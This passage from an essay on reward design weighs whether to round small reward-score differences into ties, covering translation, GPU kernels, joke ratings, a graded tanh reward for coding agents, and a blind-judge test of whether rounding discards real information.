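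The argument for rounding off score differences is weaker for translation, where a judge comparing two answers directly can see differences that separate grades miss. It fails for a GPU kernel, whose running time doesn't depend on what anyone perceives. In some tasks, the best results are far better than ordinary successes, as the experiments at Bing showed for product changes, and rounding could make them look only slightly better.

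Jokes may be another example. In *HumorGen* (2026), ratings from comparisons between jokes were strongly skewed, with the median about half a standard deviation below the average and a few jokes far above average. The researchers initially chose not to convert the ratings to ranks because doing so would discard how strongly the judges preferred one joke to another. The skew alone doesn't prove that a few jokes were much funnier, though, since rating errors could also produce it.

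A compromise is to ignore small differences but let larger ones count by degree. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for AI agents that write software. It compares attempts with the same pass or fail result, converts the comparisons to standardised scores z, and gives each attempt an extra reward based on

sign(z) × tanh(max(|z| − δ, 0)/τ)

Here δ is the width of the zone that counts as a tie, and τ sets how quickly the reward rises outside it. With δ at 0.5 and τ at 1, the reward is 0 for a z of 0.4, 0.46 for a z of 1 and 0.91 for a z of 2. The reward still levels off for exceptional attempts. Standardising the scores first can also magnify trivial differences when all the attempts are about equally good.

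A developer can collect pairs of answers whose scores would tie after rounding and have several careful judges compare each pair without seeing the scores. If the higher-scoring answer wins about 60% of the time, rounding would discard real information. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% from chance.

A result near 50% has two possible explanations, so the developer also needs to know how often the judges agree with one another. If they agree no more often than chance, the answers are probably about equally good and rounding does little harm. If they agree with one another but not with the reward model, the answers differ in quality in a way the reward model doesn't detect. Rounding would then prevent training on the wrong order, but training on the right order would require a better reward model.
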